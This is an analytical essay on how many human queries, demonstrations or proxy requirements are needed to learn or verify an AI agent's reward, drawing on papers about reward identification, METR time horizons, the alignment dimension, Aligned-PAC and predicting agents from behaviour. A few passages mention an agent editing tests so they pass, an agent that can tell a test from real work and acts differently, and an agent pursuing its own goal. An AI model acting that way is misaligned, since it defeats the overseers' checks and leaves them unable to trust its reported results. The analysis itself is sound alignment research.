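The biggest assumption in *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) is that the human and the robot share features. The paper points to methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's answers and ask for a new feature. A lab can run a similar check by hand. If people keep rejecting a tenth of the runs that score highly under the learned reward, and give the same answers when asked again, a feature is probably missing.

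Requiring known dynamics is less of a problem for code than for robots. The lab can copy a software environment, let the agent act, then restore the copy and try another action. But it can't write down the transition matrices for the rank test, and Villin and colleagues' selection rule would require training 10,000 agents per round. When the outcome depends on people, such as a customer's response to an email, the lab has no simulator and can't reset the situation to try a different action.

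The lab also can't list its environments, because next year's customers may bring software that nobody has written yet. It can still draw tasks at random from its records and make claims about the distribution they come from. These claims give little information about the worst environment, and they stop applying when the customers change.

### Hours are not steps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

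The horizon H in the theorems is the number of decisions in a run, not the length of the task in hours. A 27-hour task might take an agent 50 commands or 5,000, and the count also depends on whether a decision is a whole command or a single word.

The hours are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30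 minutes to 5 hours.

Some of the bounds grow with a high power of the number of steps per run. Increasing that number from 20 to 1,000 multiplies the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues by 125,000 and raises the warm-up minimum of Villin and colleagues to about four quadrillion demonstrations. Even with only 20 parameters, that minimum would be more than a trillion.

Hours matter because people provide the answers. If checking a run takes a tenth as long as doing the task, comparing two 27-hour runs takes 5.4 hours. The minimum of 6,644 comparisons then takes about 36,000 hours, compared with 111 hours if each comparison took one minute. Demonstrating 6,993 such tasks would take about 189,000 hours. A lab can avoid much of this time by asking about single decisions, such as whether to delete a file, as long as people can judge them without reading the whole run.

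Whether a language-model agent's action is good often depends on what happened earlier, whereas most of the theorems assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action. For example, if a customer says at the start that the agent must not touch the billing code, an edit to that code at step 400 is bad because of an instruction given hundreds of steps before.

Formally, the lab can fix this by treating the whole history as the state. But then almost no state occurs twice, and any bound that grows with the number of states becomes useless. If the agent has to remember even ten yes/no facts, 1,000 states become about a million, and the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues grows by a factor of about a million.

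Bounds for comparisons of whole runs still apply, because "edited something the customer had ruled out" can be a feature of a run. But these bounds depend on having a good list of features, which is the assumption that fails worst.

### More environments or more parameters

The query budget can stay finite even when the supply of environments is unlimited. Suppose 20 weights, the same for every codebase, describe customers' preferences about code. The counting minimum is then 133 comparisons, whether there are 10,000 codebases or ten million. If the lab doesn't choose the tasks, the centre-of-gravity method makes at most about 260 mistakes larger than 0.01, however many tasks arrive. The 1/n rate of Villin and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of environments either, although their warm-up can.

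New parameters increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose one codebase in 100 involves a preference that no earlier one did, such as a hospital's rule about patient records. After a million codebases, the lab has about 10,000 parameters and needs at least 66,600 comparisons, and the minimum keeps rising in proportion to the number of codebases. Hidden exceptions can require even more queries, because each codebase may need its own.

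A lab can estimate which kind of growth it faces by counting the codebases that involved a preference found in no other. If 30 of its first 1,000 did, about 3% of new codebases will probably involve a new preference, since any of the 1,000 could equally well have come last. The estimate covers only preferences that somebody noticed, and it assumes that future customers resemble past ones.

### The alignment dimension

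*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves exactly which reward classes allow a learner to succeed with a finite amount of data in a simplified problem where every response to a prompt is either good or bad. The learner receives m random prompts, each with k labeled responses from an existing model. Given a new prompt and k new responses, it must pick a good response with probability at least 1 − ε.

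The definition uses triples, each consisting of a prompt and two responses to it. A reward class *shatters* a set of triples if, for every way of picking a winner and a loser in each triple, some reward in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The *alignment dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable, meaning that finite m and k are enough for any accuracy and confidence, if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

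In a coding version of one of the paper's examples, an agent has to change a database and can either back it up first or change it directly. Backing it up first is always acceptable, but changing it directly is acceptable only in some tasks, with no pattern to which ones. Identifying the reward function would require a label for every task, which is impossible if there are infinitely many.

The alignment dimension is nevertheless 0, because no reward in the class accepts the direct change and rejects the backup. The learner needs no labels, since it can pick the backup whenever it is among the k responses. If all k responses are direct changes, a direct change must be acceptable, assuming at least one response is good. A learner that first fits a reward to the labels can do worse, because its fitted reward may accept direct changes in every task it hasn't seen. It could then pick a direct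 change that the true reward rejects.

Now suppose every customer accepts exactly one of two file formats, again with no pattern. With n customers the class shatters n triples, so with unlimited customers its dimension is infinite. No finite number of labels is enough, because most of the work can always come from customers the lab hasn't asked.

The dimension stays finite when prompts share the same features and weights. Suppose people accept a response when a weighted sum of its p known features exceeds a threshold, which may differ between prompts. For any given prompt, an accepted response then has a higher sum than a rejected one. The winner of each triple therefore depends only on whether the difference in features lies on one side or the other of a plane through zero, and such planes can produce every pattern of winners on at most p triples. With 20 shared weights, the dimension is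 at most 20, even if there are infinitely many prompts.

The method behind the theorem trains a comparator to recognise the good response in a pair, then holds a tournament among the k candidates. If each response is good with probability at least γ, it needs

$$k\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac2\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\epsilon}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\right),$$

where d is the alignment dimension. For d = 20, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 11 responses per prompt and about 280,000 prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's lower bound shows only that a learner can fail badly if m is at most d/(4k²), which is less than one prompt here. Hanneke and colleagues leave the optimal number open, along with the case where people compare responses instead of labelling them good or bad.

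The condition on γ is hard to meet on long tasks. If a task takes 100 decisions and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, only 0.6% of whole runs are good. The lab then needs about 900 runs per task and 1.8 billion tasks. A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't guarantee that γ is 0.5 for 27-hour tasks, because a model that always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest also averages 50%.

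### How many requirements to check

People may find it easier to state many specific requirements than to agree on one reward. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) base a framework called *Aligned-PAC* on this idea (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Each requirement, called a *proxy*, consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations and a maximum acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might limit collisions in hazardous situations and another might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads. Imitating human drivers more closely than the second proxy requires can't make up for failing the first.

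The lab draws proxies at random from a distribution and asks whether success on them extends to proxies it hasn't seen. For an agent that is already trained, the answer doesn't depend on how complicated the agent is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a pass/fail test that uses

$$\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil\ \text{proxies and}\ \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil\ \text{examples of each.}$$

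The margin γ is the amount by which the agent must exceed a threshold for the failure to count. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the lab needs 600 proxies with 35 runs each, or 21,000 runs. An agent that fails more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of passing every proxy. With 35 runs, the lab detects any such failure at least half the time, so each proxy exposes a bad agent with probability at least 0.005. The probability that all 600 proxies miss it is therefore at most $e^{-3}$.

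It takes more proxies, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε², to measure how much worse the agent does on new requirements than on its training requirements. The simpler of the paper's two estimators needs about 350,000 proxies for an accuracy of 0.01. The lower bound has the same order but a small constant, so it comes to only 156.

These results don't determine how many requirements a lab should train on, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open. By a simple argument, if the lab picks its agent from a finite list of M candidates and can measure each loss exactly, ln(M/δ)/ε proxies are enough, or about 1,700 for a million candidates. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same formula gives more than a trillion, because the parameters have so many possible settings. The paper also has a training method, proxy-boosting, that provably satisfies all the training requirements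 under certain assumptions. With 600 requirements and a safety margin of 0.1, its theorem requires training about 30,000 models, and the guarantee doesn't extend to unseen requirements.

The pass/fail test works only once per set of proxies. If the agent fails and the lab corrects it, the lab has to draw a new set, so ten rounds of corrections can use up 6,000 proxies.

Somebody also has to write the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could do it, but warn that it may share blind spots with the agent that has to meet them. METR tried something similar when it asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, a lab should probably plan on having people write, or at least check, most of its requirements.

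### Predicting an agent somewhere new

A random sample of requirements provides no guarantee about an environment outside the distribution. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can still infer about an agent in such an environment. Their problem is almost the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, since the observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs about how the world works. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it.

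Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A always works for these patients, and treatment B works for half of them. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has brought to that level. The observer can't be sure that the system will choose A, because the observer has only seen people who have this blood pressure naturally. The other 60% might respond differently once they take the drug, and the system may believe that they would do better on B.

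When the observer knows nothing else about the patient, their Theorem 1 reduces to a simple test. The observer can rule out treatment B if and only if

$$P_A(\text{this blood pressure, works})+P_B(\text{this blood pressure, fails})>1.$$

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out B. With the same success rates, the sum would exceed 1 if more than two thirds of patients had this blood pressure naturally. So behaviour is a good guide to a new environment only when that environment resembles situations that were already common.

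Watching the agent in several environments gives tighter limits (Theorem 2). But if the agent knows that some mechanism has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how much behaviour has been recorded (Theorem 3). The same is true if the agent pursues a goal of its own with no known relation to the intended one. If the two goals usually agree, the observer can still derive weaker limits.

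A lab could therefore identify the right reward, train an agent that pursues it, and still be unable to predict what the agent will do for a new kind of customer. The theorems cover inference from behaviour alone. A lab can also ask the agent what it expects to happen, or examine the network, but must then judge how far to trust the results.

### Cheaper targets

If a lab can't identify the reward function, it can aim for low regret on a stated distribution of tasks. Hanneke and colleagues restate a bound from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* under which regret after m random demonstrations is on the order of (log N)/m for N candidate rewards. Ignoring constants, a regret of 0.01 takes about 9,200 demonstrations for 20 weights with 100 distinguishable values each, and about 460,000 for 1,000 such weights.

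That is far more than 6,644 comparisons, but with this target the lab doesn't need to choose environments or understand their dynamics. The guarantee covers only the average over that distribution, so the agent could still fail every time in a rare kind of task.

Deferring to a person when the candidate rewards disagree gives a stronger guarantee. The agent gives a response only if it is acceptable under every reward in the feasible set, and asks the person if there is no such response. As long as the true reward is in that set, the agent never does anything unacceptable without asking, even if the lab has made very few queries.

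An agent that asks for approval as tasks come up may interrupt people many more times than it would with well-chosen queries. Suppose the agent may spend money up to an unknown limit, a whole number of dollars between 0 and 1,000. The lab could find the limit with ten yes-or-no questions. If the tasks instead call for spending $1, then $2, then $3 and so on, each approval rules out only one possible limit, and the agent may have to ask 1,000 times.

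More informative answers reduce the number of queries an agent needs. If people could say exactly what each option is worth, an agent with d unknown weights would ask at most d times. Similarly, an agent that learns the exact size of each mistake makes at most d mistakes.

Deferral can also be too cautious. Hanneke and colleagues describe a class in which one response is acceptable in every task except possibly one, which is unknown. Suppose backing up a database is acceptable on every server except one, whose disk is so full that a backup would crash it. For each unlabeled server, the backup is unacceptable under one of the remaining reward functions, and making the change without a backup is unacceptable under another. A deferring agent would therefore ask about every new server until it found the exception, while an agent that always made a backup would be wrong about only one server.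 Avoiding that one error may well justify the interruptions if a crash would do serious harm, as it could in a hospital.

The guarantee fails if the true reward isn't in the feasible set, whether because people gave biased answers or because a feature is missing. In the earlier example, every candidate reward is higher when the tests pass, so the agent edits the tests without asking.

### Testing a given agent

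A lab that already knows what it wants can test a finished agent instead of identifying its reward. Brown and colleagues, who compare this to a driving test, call an agent ε-aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy's expected return under the human's reward is within ε of the optimum.

They prove that two queries are enough to check this in every environment with the same states and reward. Amin and Singh's algorithm needs on the order of log d + log(1/ε) queries to learn the reward. The gambles in that algorithm suggest why checking takes fewer. Suppose a state is worth 0.37 on the scale from the worst state to the best. In the first environment, the agent can stay or take a gamble with a 36% chance of the best state and otherwise the worst, and it should stay. In the second, the chance is 38%, and it should gamble. An agent that values the state at 0.5 stays both times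 and fails. Each environment can test all the states at once, although an agent that is indifferent to everything could pass by luck.

In the running case, each query covers 998 states, so the test takes 1,996 trajectories if each one shows a single choice. The agent produces them, so they don't take up an operator's time. But the tester has to know its own reward exactly and be able to build any environment, and the agent has to maximise the same reward everywhere. A language-model agent that can tell a test from real work may not maximise the same reward in both.

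The tests become less conclusive when the tester has less control. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask what the agent would do in particular states, because an agent that gives the right answer once may act differently the next time. If the agent is rational, shares the human's features and reports its preferences between trajectories truthfully, exact verification becomes possible. In a small grid with grass, water and a goal, two preference questions were enough.

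When the human can't write down a reward, the tester first has to learn about it from the human's preferences. In a driving simulator with simulated human answers, Brown and colleagues reduced 100 preferences to a six-question test that classified every test reward correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences reached only 72% accuracy. So a short test can be enough when the tester's values are clear, but real people's answers may not be clear enough to build one.

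### The case for and against using the bounds

The bounds are most defensible as minimums. Missing features, unknown dynamics and long histories mostly make a learner's job harder, so a budget that is too small for a learner without these problems should also be too small for one that has them. Suppose a developer claims to have learned 1,000 independent preferences to an accuracy of 0.01 from 500 yes/no answers. Those answers contain at most 500 of the 6,644 bits required, whatever model the developer used. The bounds also show that sharing parameters across environments lowers the minimum budget, while using fewer environments may not.

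However, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people want. If it assigns the true reward a probability of one in a thousand, about ten well-chosen questions could be enough, and the minimum of 6,644 would not apply. Nobody knows how to measure this prior knowledge precisely, so nobody knows which minimum applies. The upper bounds are even less useful, and a budget based on them would only appear rigorous. They depend on features that the lab doesn't have, and even in small grids where all the assumptions held, one of them was 180 billion times the number of queries needed.

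The upper bounds therefore can't serve as budgets for these agents, but the minimums can still be used to question a claim. The developer with 500 answers has to explain where the other 6,144 bits came from. If they came from the model's earlier training, the model should predict most people's answers before it sees any of them, and a few hundred new comparisons would show whether it can.
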